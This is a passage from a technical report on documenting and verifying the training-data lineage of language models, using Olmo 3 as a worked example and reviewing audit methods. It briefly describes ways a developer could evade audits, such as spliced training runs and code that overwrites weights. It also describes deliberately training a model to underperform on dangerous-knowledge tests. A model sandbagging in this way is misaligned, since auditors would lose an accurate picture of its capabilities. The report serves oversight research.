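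Adhikesaven and colleagues also use operations as links, because one model can write, rewrite and score data for the same release. A plain "depends on" link would not distinguish those roles.

Tracing the record backwards from the release keeps it short by leaving out dead ends. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think, they tried four learning rates and kept two of the resulting checkpoints. During pretraining, they also averaged sets of four checkpoints at regular intervals, purely to measure progress. The discarded checkpoints and the averages influenced the team's decisions, much as a benchmark does, but they are not part of the released model and added no text to its training.

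### The closure rule

A record is closed if it meets two conditions:

1. Every checkpoint on the path leads back either to random initialisation (the random numbers that a new model starts from) or to an outside model that has its own closed record.
2. The developer has listed the inputs to every weight update on the path.

Together these conditions let an auditor work out *T*, the set of all text that ever changed the weights. For a model with weights θ, the set builds up as follows, where ∪ means "everything in either set":

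*T*(random initialisation) = nothing

*T*(θ after training on *D*) = *T*(θ) ∪ *D*

*T*(merge of *A* and *B*) = *T*(*A*) ∪ *T*(*B*)

*T*(θ after conversion) = *T*(θ)

If the path ends at an outside model without a record, *T* is unknown for that model and for everything built on it. Adding clean data later doesn't change this. Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is in this position. A company in this situation should mark the record as incomplete at that point and name the outside model.

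The record must include the training history of any model whose weights the new model inherits. If another model only wrote part of *D*, the developer lists that text and names the model, but doesn't need its training history, because the student gets facts from it only through the text. Soft distillation is an exception. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which no text filter can check, so it would be safer to treat the teacher as a parent.

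An auditor can do a simple sum to look for gaps in the second condition. Training software numbers its updates, so the number of steps times the tokens per step should equal the tokens listed for the stage. The long-context run of Olmo 3 32B ended at step 11,921, and each step used 128 sequences of 65,536 tokens:

11,921 × 128 × 65,536 ≈ 100.0 billion tokens

This matches the 100 billion that Ettinger and colleagues list for the stage. It is also good evidence that the finished base model's total is 5.8 trillion, not the 6.2 trillion printed in their results. Checking the sum catches bookkeeping errors, but it can't prove that the developer listed every run.

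### Fields for every training link

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | A hash of the checkpoint before and after |
| Dataset | Name, version and a hash of the files that the training software read |
| Tokens | The number trained on, and the number of distinct tokens |
| Loss mask | Which tokens were targets and which the model only read |
| Hazardous-data filter | Version and threshold, or "not filtered" |
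| Dates | Start and end of the run |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one byte changes. The hash in a lineage record has to come from the files used in training, because a published copy may differ. Ettinger and colleagues describe the mixes they released as "reconstructions" of the data sampled during the training runs. Their copies include every token the model trained on, which is what an auditor most needs, but a hash of them would not match a hash of the original files.

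The token field needs two numbers, the tokens in the dataset and the tokens trained on, because models often train on the same text more than once. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think for two passes over the data and list 45.2 billion total tokens. If that figure counts the data once, the model trained on about 90 billion tokens and the average example has about 20,000. If it already includes both passes, the average example has about 10,000. Both averages are plausible. Filtering can also cause repeats. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass so that they would train on as many tokens as the unfiltered baseline.

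A lineage record needs a separate filter field for each link. One of O'Brien's models had a strong filter on its pretraining data and a weak one on its annealing data, a difference that labeling the whole model "filtered" would have hidden. To keep the share of science text about the same, O'Brien's team also replaced the documents it removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. A developer who does this should record the replacements, since they are the borderline documents an auditor would want to sample.

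An explicit "not filtered" is much more useful than a blank, which leaves readers guessing, as they must about post-training for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

A lineage record needs dates to show which links came after an audit. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for another 21 days after its first release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. A record signed at the first release would not cover the additional training.

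### Extra fields for merges, generated data and reinforcement learning

For a merge, the developer should list every parent checkpoint, its share and the merging method. This step is easy to forget because it uses no dataset. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the parent-model field on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of the models there document no parent. Outsiders can sometimes check this field for open-weight models. For one published merge, Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the parents' shares from samples of the weights and came within 0.011 of the published values.

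For generated data, the developer should give the exact version of the model that wrote it, the prompts, any source text, and whether the hazardous-data filter ran on the output. The prompts show how much the model could have added from its own training. A model told to "write a lesson on this subject" can add much more than one told to "rewrite this page more clearly." The exact version matters because a company can update a model without changing its name. Ettinger and colleagues give GPT-4.1 with a date stamp in one place and without it in others.

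This information may not be recoverable from the weights later. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. On its benchmarks, the test perfectly separated true descendants, including fine-tuned and merged models, from models that had only learned from another model's output. The test could therefore help check the parent field, but a distilled model looks unrelated to its teacher, so the developer has to declare that link.

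Reinforcement learning needs the most extra fields:

- the version of each environment
- the tools that the model could use, and whether it had web access
- the scoring method, including any model that acted as judge
- the saved transcripts, marked to show which ones the model trained on

The marking is necessary because developers discard some attempts. Ettinger and colleagues discarded any group of eight answers that all received the same score, since the model learns nothing from such a group. They kept drawing new prompts until the batch was full.

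Saving everything takes few resources compared with training. Ettinger and colleagues report an average answer length of 14,628 tokens. At that length, the answers that Olmo 3.1 Think trained on come to about 34 billion tokens, or 138 gigabytes at four bytes per token, which would fit on a laptop. Agents that browse the web produce far more text per attempt, but the developer would want to save the pages they visit anyway, before those pages change or disappear.

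A model can belong in this part of the record even if it neither wrote nor scored anything the new model saw. To save time, Ettinger and colleagues started the 32B model's prompt list from the one they had prepared for the 7B model. They had made that list by having the 7B model attempt each prompt eight times and removing those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The 7B model can't have passed on any facts this way, but it affected what the 32B model practised on, so the record should list it as a filter.

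### Retrieval

The developer should list retrieval sources separately, because retrieval doesn't change the weights. The list would name the search tools and document libraries that the developer connects to the model, with dates. For an open-weight model, it can cover only what the developer ships, since anyone can connect other tools.

Retrieved text moves into the main graph when someone saves it for training. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues let an agent search the web to produce examples of tool use, had GPT-5 summarise the long pages the agent fetched, and kept only the summaries in the training data. The record would list those summaries as generated data, with GPT-5 as the writer and the web pages as the source. The loss mask has its own field because it determines whether the model trained to produce the summaries or only read them.

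### Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, traced backwards

Ettinger and colleagues set out to publish every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency, so their model is a good test of the format. From the released weights, the path runs as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning from step 750 to step 2,300, in environments built from 104,869 prompts. Programs scored most answers and Qwen3 32B judged the rest.
2. Reinforcement learning from the start to step 750, on the same prompts. The result was Olmo 3 Think.
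3. Preference training on 200,000 pairs of answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer in each pair, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one.
4. A merge of two fine-tuned checkpoints.
5. Two fine-tuning runs on the same examples at different learning rates. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the answers.
6. A merge of three checkpoints from the end of the long-context run, at steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921.
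7. The long-context run, on 100 billion tokens. About two thirds came from the mid-training mix and the rest were scientific papers, some with exercises that an older Olmo model wrote.
8. A merge of two mid-trained checkpoints.
9. Two mid-training runs on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders.
10. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, from random initialisation.

The path has twelve operations, because the fine-tuning and mid-training entries each stand for two runs. An audit of the pretraining corpus covers one of the twelve operations.

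The three merges added nothing to *T*, because the checkpoints in each merge had trained on the same data or on earlier and later parts of one run.

No outside weights enter the path, so it satisfies the first condition of the closure rule. The second condition is harder to judge, but the public data covers much of what it requires. The filter field for biology and chemistry would read "not filtered" on every training link.

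Most of the entries in such a record come from the stages after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues list six sources for the pretraining mix and 74 for the later stages: 24 for mid-training, 16 for fine-tuning, 21 for preference training and 13 for reinforcement learning. Some of the 74 are repeats because the same source appears at more than one stage.

### How much does an audit of pretraining cover?

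By tokens, it seems to cover nearly everything. The base model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, 200 billion in the two mid-training runs and 100 billion in the long-context run:

5.5 / (5.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 5.5 / 5.8 ≈ 95%

Counting post-training, including both fine-tuning runs, lowers the main corpus's share of training tokens to between 91% and 93%. The exact share depends on whether the 45.2 billion tokens listed for fine-tuning cover one pass over the data or both. For Apertus 70B, with 12 trillion tokens in its main corpus and 3 trillion afterwards, the share is 80%.

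These percentages treat every token as equally important, and an auditor looking for hazardous text cares about where that text is. Suppose that hazardous text is *k* times as common in the later data as in the audited corpus. For Olmo 3's token counts, the audited part then holds this share of all the hazardous text that the model read:

share = 5.5 / (5.5 + 0.3*k*)

| How much denser the later data is (*k*) | Share of hazardous text in the audited corpus |
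|---|---|
| Equally dense | 95% |
| 10 times | 65% |
| 50 times | 27% |
| 100 times | 15% |

A factor of 50 is plausible because the filter itself can create it. O'Brien's blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test. If a filter that good ran only on the pretraining corpus, it would leave one fiftieth of the hazardous text there. Later data that was as hazardous as the raw corpus would then be 50 times as dense in hazardous text as the filtered corpus. The 95% therefore means less as the filter on the audited corpus gets better.

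The table's 27% for Olmo 3 may be too low. About 130 billion of the 300 billion later tokens come from the same sources as the pretraining mix, such as its better web pages and its crawl of scientific papers. If the team drew these tokens from copies it had already filtered, only about 170 billion tokens would be unfiltered, and the figure would rise to about 40%. If it went back to the raw copies, 27% would stand. The dataset hashes in the record would show which copies it used.

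### Counting flagged documents instead

A count of flagged documents at each stage would be more useful than the share of tokens. The developer would run one version of its hazardous-data filter, at fixed thresholds, over the data for every training link and report how many documents it flagged. O'Brien and colleagues published such rates for both of their stages, but few if any commercial developers do.

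A developer that counts only the documents above the threshold it filtered with will always get zero, so it should also count with a lower threshold. In O'Brien's annealing mix, 4.96% of documents scored above the lower of the team's two thresholds and 2.02% scored above the higher one. Filtering at the higher threshold would leave in the 2.94% of the original mix that scored between the two, and the developer should sample from those documents.

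The blocklist alone would be a poor way to count hazardous documents, since most of what it flags is ordinary biology. It flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, and filtering at the higher threshold would only have reduced this to about 7.3%. An auditor who saw 7.3% at one stage and 9.4% at another might well conclude that the two were similar, even though only the first had been filtered to remove its most hazardous documents.

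The developer should also count the tokens in each flagged document, multiply by the number of times the model trained on it, and add up the results. The average scientific paper in Olmo 3's pool is about 11 times as long as the average web page, so a stage made of papers could have few flagged documents but a lot of flagged text. The developer can also compare this total with the token counts used in experiments, such as the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's fine-tuning attack.

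A count omits whatever the filter fails to recognise, such as some plain-language rewrites. Still, an auditor could use a jump in the count from one stage to the next to decide where to start reading, and publishing the count discloses almost nothing about the training recipe.

### What "Attesting LLM Pipelines" would record

The closest published proposal is *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a short position paper on security with no experiments. A company that downloads a model may get a file that someone has tampered with, or one that runs malicious code when it loads. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks signed claims about a model before letting it into a trusted system, and quarantines or blocks the model if the evidence is missing or bad.

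They list six training claims:

1. data lineage, meaning dataset names, versions or hashes, and sampling policies
2. code lineage, meaning training scripts, configuration and the exact version of the code
3. a snapshot of the software environment
4. a hashed summary of settings such as learning rate, batch size and random seeds
5. the type of hardware and its software versions, also hashed
6. start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and hashes of the output files

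Six release claims cover safe use, including the file format, malware scan results and the permissions the model needs. The developer signs the claims and ties them to the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach them to a different file. A lineage record for hazardous data should be signed and tied to the model file in the same way.

| Field | In the six training claims? |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and hash | Yes |
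| Start and end dates | Yes |
| Tokens trained on from each dataset | No |
| Filter version and threshold | No |
| Parent checkpoints and merge shares | No |
| Model and prompts behind generated data | No |
| Environment version, tools and transcripts | No |
| Retrieval sources | No |
| A path back to random initialisation | No |

An auditor could recover some of the missing fields from the others. The training scripts might show the loss mask and include the filter's code. The batch size and step count would give the number of tokens, but Tan and colleagues hash these settings. An auditor can use a hash to confirm a number the developer has disclosed, but not to work out an undisclosed one.

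The biggest difference is that Tan and colleagues' proposal doesn't record the path through training that led to a model. It attaches claims to a single training run and the file that run produces. A merged checkpoint isn't produced by a training run, so it isn't clear what its training claims would be. Olmo 3.1 Think would need claims for nine runs and a way to link them. These gaps aren't faults in the proposal, since a company worried about malware has little reason to care how many virology papers a model was trained on. The extra fields could be added to the same signed format.

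### Cost and trade secrets

Computing the record costs little. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, and one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would get through it in under seven hours. Counting flagged documents costs a little more. At the speed of O'Brien's filter run, 80 GPUs would need about 20 hours for Olmo 3's 300 billion later tokens. This would cost about 3,100 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use. At that price, they put the cost of training the first 32B Think model at 2.75 million dollars.

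Keeping the record takes more work, and how much depends on when the developer starts. Even a model's own developers have trouble reconstructing its history afterwards, but software can do most of the job if it runs during training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which reports on post-training models from the DeepSeek-V4 family, describes a chain of five stages: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. At each stage, software writes a manifest, a small file describing what happened. It saves one copy in a central registry and another beside the weights or results, so that anyone who receives the files can trace them without access to the registry. This shows that the bookkeeping is practical. However, the chain starts from DeepSeek's weights, so the record would cover the whole training history only if DeepSeek supplied its own.

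Secrecy is the stronger objection. The names and proportions of datasets, the prompts for generated data and the design of environments make up much of what a developer knows that its rivals don't. The European Commission kept the exact mix of data out of its public form for this reason. A developer could keep two versions of the record, a complete one for a confidential auditor and a public one that lists the stages, the filter on each and the flagged counts, with datasets identified only by number. If the public version includes hashes, anyone can hash a public dataset and look for a match, which would reveal that the developer used it. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string before hashing, and can share the string with the auditor.

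A full record could also create legal problems. Some licences restrict how people may use a model's output, so a developer who lists the model behind every dataset might be recording evidence for a dispute. Ettinger and colleagues avoided the problem by making their own versions of datasets with restrictive licences, using Qwen3 instead of Meta's Llama for the rewriting. Less careful developers might prefer not to know which models produced their data. Developers could write the record more safely if the auditor were bound by confidentiality, though a court could presumably still demand it.

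### A lighter record of the later stages

A developer whose pretraining corpus has already been audited could reasonably record only the data added after it. This would avoid documenting trillions of tokens a second time and focus the effort on later text, which may have the most effect. Ettinger and colleagues likewise concentrated their search for leaked test questions on the later stages of training.

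The lighter record must still link to the earlier stage by giving the hash of the audited corpus, the hash of the checkpoint trained on it, and the number of training steps between them. Otherwise the record could miss data used between the two stages, for instance if the developer's "pretraining corpus" stopped at 30 trillion tokens and the model trained on another 5 trillion before anything called mid-training began.

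The lighter record supplements an audit but can't replace one. Rathi and Radford's test of a delayed filter suggests that clean later stages don't make up for an unfiltered start. A company that builds on another developer's weights can usually write only the lighter record. If nobody has audited the original model's corpus, the claim about the model remains unsupported, however carefully the company documents its own work.

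## Can an auditor tell that the record is complete?

An auditor can often confirm that a developer trained on the data it listed. Confirming that the developer trained on nothing else is much harder, and no method can yet do so with certainty for a frontier model. The best tools re-run parts of the training, and published tests of them cover only models of up to about a billion weights.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe disclosures in terms of precision and recall. A disclosure has high precision if the developer used everything in it, and high recall if it leaves nothing out. Recall is hard to test because an auditor needs to know which documents to look for, and the disclosure doesn't identify the missing ones.

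An auditor cannot tell from a valid signature that a record is complete. In the scheme that Tan and colleagues propose, a developer that has forgotten a dataset will sign a record without it, and the signature will still verify. The scheme's gate holds back a model if a required field is empty, but an unlisted dataset leaves no empty field. Tan and colleagues do not claim completeness against attackers who adapt.

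### Re-running training from saved checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to let a developer convince an auditor that particular data produced particular weights, which they call "proof-of-training-data". Repeating the whole training run would verify this but take as much computation as the original, so they check samples. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and trusts the auditor to keep them secret.

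The method starts before training:

1. The developer hashes every document *d*, joins the hashes, adds a random number *r*, and hashes the result to get a seed: *s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*dₐ*) ∘ *r*), where ∘ means "joined to".
2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's initial weights and the order in which it will read the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
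4. The auditor recomputes the seed from the data and checks that the initial weights and the order match.
5. The auditor runs cheap tests on every segment, using about 1% of its text.
6. The auditor re-runs any suspicious segments, plus some chosen at random, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The seed prevents a developer from training on one dataset and inventing a cleaner one afterwards. Changing even one character in a document would completely change the reading order, which would then no longer match the checkpoints.

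The cheap tests use an effect that Choi and colleagues found in their experiments. A model fits a passage unusually well just after training on it, and they measure this as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

If a developer made up a checkpoint, the passages from the segment before it would show no jump in memorisation. The auditor needs four sets of loss measurements, each on 1% of the text, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computing as a training step. The total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the computing used in the original training.

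Re-running a segment of training is the decisive test, but random variation in the hardware means it never reproduces the weights exactly. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the distance between the re-run checkpoint and the saved one by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the ratio is above a set tolerance, the declared data probably doesn't explain the checkpoint.

They tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained in 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each, and simulated several ways of cheating. In one, they added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The memorisation test detected neither addition, because an auditor can run it only on documents the developer has handed over. Re-running the segment exposed both. They also found the memorisation effect in published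 Pythia models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

The 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million in O'Brien's fine-tuning attack. But larger runs have larger segments. If the developer of a model like Olmo 3 32B saved 1,000 checkpoints during pretraining, each segment between checkpoints would hold 5.5 billion tokens, and 305 million would be about 5.5% of one.

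### Joining the segments

Re-running a segment directly tests precision, but an auditor can get at recall by joining the segments end to end:

*W*₀ → *W*₁ → *W*₂ → … → *Wₘ* = released weights

Here *W*₀ is the set of initial weights that the seed fixes, and each later *W* is a saved checkpoint. If training on the declared text for each segment turns one checkpoint into the next, and the last checkpoint is the released file, then no other data was used beyond what the tolerance allows. Starting from *W*₀ also rules out a hidden parent model.

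The easiest check, which requires no re-running, is to confirm that the checkpoint that ends one stage has the same hash as the checkpoint that starts the next. If a team ran an unlisted stage between them, the hashes will differ. This is probably the most useful test for honest mistakes, but it misses an unlisted source mixed into a listed stage. To catch that, the auditor has to compare token counts or re-run the segment.

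A dishonest developer could hide the early part of a training run by splicing the later part onto a different run. Choi and colleagues simulated this too. The weights jumped much further than usual at the splice, and the checkpoint after it had not memorised the text that supposedly came before. When they filled the gap with artificial checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints on either side, these failed the memorisation test.

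Real pipelines also have jumps with legitimate causes. Olmo 3's learning rate rises again at the start of mid-training, so its weights probably start moving faster there. An auditor should therefore routinely re-run the segments on both sides of every stage boundary.

Random sampling works well only against hidden data that is spread widely. If a share *f* of the segments contains undeclared text and the auditor re-runs *q* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

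1 − (1 − *f*)^*q*

An auditor who re-runs ten training segments chosen at random has a 65% chance of including an affected one if a tenth of the segments are affected, but only a 5% chance if one in 200 is. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, and a small hazardous mix near the end of training fits that description. The memorisation effect also seems to weaken late in training as the learning rate falls.

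An auditor can re-run a larger share of some training stages than of others. For example, the mid-training and long-context stages of Olmo 3's 32B model make up about 5% of its next-token training, so an auditor could re-run both stages in full and re-run a sample of the rest.

Re-running the training can miss cheating in the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rival states could check each other's AI projects, gives the example of code that appears to train the model but overwrites its weights with values hidden in the "data". A re-run would overwrite the weights in the same way and match perfectly, so the auditor has to check the code as well.

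### Why reinforcement learning breaks the fixed order

The seed depends on a hash of all the data, so the data has to exist before training starts. A developer can still handle a pipeline with several datasets by computing a new seed for each one, as long as each is large enough that nobody could try every order. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its training text during training, so the developer can't hash that text in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

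The loss matters because the fixed order also blocks a known attack. Someone who knows a model's current weights can construct a batch of text that changes them in almost any way they choose. A developer could use such batches to build a false history that leads to the real weights. If the order is random, the developer can't know which weights a document will update, but in reinforcement learning the developer knows the current weights when the next batch appears.

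Baker and colleagues propose replacing the fixed order with several weaker constraints. One is to check the generated data. The developer would hand over the program that produced the data, and the auditor would look for odd token statistics in the data or have another model read it for signs of manipulation.

Another is to require the training code to have a standard form:

*Wᵢ*₊₁ = *Wᵢ* + *u*(*g*₁, …, *gᵢ*)

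Here *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on batch *i*, and *u* is a short update rule. Common reinforcement-learning methods fit this form. The auditor supplies the code that connects the parts and runs each part in isolation, so a program cannot simply overwrite the weights.

Baker and colleagues also suggest re-running a sample of a model's outputs, since the hardware's random variation seems controllable with little overhead when a model is only generating text. An auditor could apply this to reinforcement learning by regenerating an answer from the saved checkpoint, prompt and random seed, then comparing it with the saved transcript. If 1% of the answers in a run had come from somewhere else, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. However, the weights change at every step, so the auditor could only do this for steps whose checkpoint the developer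 had kept or could rebuild. Answers that used a live web page would also need a saved copy of the page.

### Accounting for the computing

Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem from false declarations. Their approach is to estimate how much work a data centre's chips did and see whether the declared training explains it:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

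Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload reaches, and it can range from under 1% to about 90%. An auditor has to estimate it, which leaves a wide margin of error.

Compute accounting could expose a large hidden training stage but not a small one. At the speed of O'Brien's full training run, the 305 million tokens in the fine-tuning attack would take about nine GPU-hours, under 0.06% of that run. Baker and colleagues mention that the time of day alone changed Meta's Llama 3 training speed by 1% to 2%, which could hide a difference that small. They designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so it wasn't meant to catch such small stages.

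Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting a small, tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip. It would issue signed receipts that include hashes of the data used and can be traced back to the random initial weights. These receipts would come close to an automatic lineage record, but the hardware still has to be built, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

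### Zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prove that a released model was trained from a particular public model, with a declared training program, on data from a collection the developer had committed to in advance.

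The developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting model and the training settings. For each training step, software then produces a proof that the batch came from the hashed data and that the update followed the declared rules. Each proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so the steps form a chain. The software combines these proofs into one proof for the whole run.

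Training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, reduces the computation needed for the proof. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-8 adapter (rank sets the adapter's size) has about 65,500 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. With adapters of rank 8 and 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens, proving each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in under 200 milliseconds. One of the datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at 64 examples per step. Proving those steps one after another at the reported speeds would take 15 to 27 hours.

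For this one stretch of training, the proof covers recall as well as precision, because an undeclared update would break the chain of hashes. It has three limits for an auditor of hazardous data:

- It says nothing about how the public starting model was trained. If that model learned from unfiltered text, the proof is still valid.
- The developer can cap the number of examples from a category, but the software relies on the labels attached to the examples. A virology paper labelled "general science" would pass, so someone still has to run a hazardous-data filter on the committed data.
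- It covers adapters. A mid-training stage updates all the weights on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and a proof of that would be far more expensive.

### Testing the finished model

An auditor can also test, without relying on the record, whether the model can answer questions about material the filter should have removed. If it clearly can, the material may have come in through an unlisted dataset, the filter may have missed it in a listed one, or the answers may be inferable from permitted material. The auditor then has a reason to recheck the record, even if every signature is valid.

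Running the same test on the checkpoint from the end of each stage could show which stage introduced the knowledge. However, scores can rise for harmless reasons, such as the exam practice O'Brien's unfiltered model seems to have had during annealing.

A low score is weaker evidence that nothing leaked than a high score is that something did. On O'Brien's tests, a difference of less than about four points between two models could be due to chance, and filtering lowered the scores by only about 8 to 12 points. A leak that restored a third of the lost knowledge could therefore easily go unnoticed. Auditing a commercial model is usually harder, because there is no matching model trained on unfiltered data to compare it with.

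The model may also have the knowledge without showing it on tests. Ordinary refusal training can lower a score without removing the knowledge, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against such deliberate training "a very difficult open problem". An auditor can reduce the risk by testing the checkpoint from before refusal training, and by briefly fine-tuning a copy to see whether the knowledge comes back unusually fast.

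Asking a model to recite specific documents is an unreliable way to tell whether it was trained on them. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise text without ever reproducing it, and they cite work in which models completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

For hazardous text, though, the auditor has a list of what to look for, which most people searching for missing data lack. The developer has kept, or could keep, the documents that its filter removed. The auditor could compare the model's loss on those documents with its loss on similar papers published after training ended. An unusually low loss on the removed documents would suggest that some of them got back into the training data. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation fades after its initial peak, so the test should work best for text that entered late in training. It would miss hazardous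 documents that were never in the original crawl.

### Publishing a record and verifying it

Laws on training data mostly require developers to publish information, and Shen and colleagues argue that this often achieves little because nobody checks the information. They compare these laws with American food labeling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped randomly sampling labels, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading ones. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but there is no comparable test for a dataset missing from a list.

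Developers can also have an incentive to leave data out of the record. Under the Californian law that would probably apply, the fine for a violation is up to 2,500 dollars, while an honest list could give copyright holders grounds for a much larger lawsuit. Virology papers are often under copyright, so this incentive extends to the data that matters here. Under pressure from lobbyists, legislators also weakened the law before it passed by changing the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

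There is still a good case for publishing an incomplete record. Shen and colleagues accept that simple documentation is enough for some purposes, and that journalists, academics and nonprofits can use details that ordinary readers would ignore. Insiders can also contradict a written record. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees to check a company's declarations against what they know, which seems well suited to catching honest omissions. An engineer who assembled a mid-training mix would notice if it were missing from the declarations.

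The main risk is that people treat a partial record as complete. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build a way to verify them. On that advice, a law could start with items an auditor can check today, such as the checkpoint hashes at each stage boundary and the number of documents the filter flagged in each dataset, rather than simply demand a "complete" record.

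### Which checks work at frontier scale?

| Check | What it can show about missing data | Usable on a frontier model now? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Nothing | Yes |
| Matching hashes at stage boundaries | A missing stage | Yes |
| Steps multiplied by tokens per step | Missing tokens | Yes |
| Staff interviews | Whatever staff know and will say | Yes |
| Tests on the finished model | A leak, if the score is high | Yes, but a low score proves little |
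| Re-running segments | Extra data in the segments re-run | In principle, on the developer's own chips |
| Data order fixed by a hash | That nobody invented the dataset afterwards | Only for new runs, and not for reinforcement learning |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Any undeclared update to an adapter | Only for adapters |
| Compute accounting | A large hidden run | Not yet |
| Receipts from special hardware | Potentially any undeclared training | No |

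Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods relying on chips and sensors could probably be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress, while methods relying on people needed little preparation. An auditor can therefore do a lot now to find accidental gaps in the record, but far less to detect deliberate concealment.

Re-running training is the check most likely to move up the table soon. The auditor would need hardware similar to the developer's, which few auditors have. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead re-run a chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor could then pick a smaller piece to verify, and they could repeat this until the piece is small enough for the auditor to re-run. This works only if the developer kept the original checkpoints, random seeds and data order, most of which are easy to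 save during training but hard or impossible to recover later.
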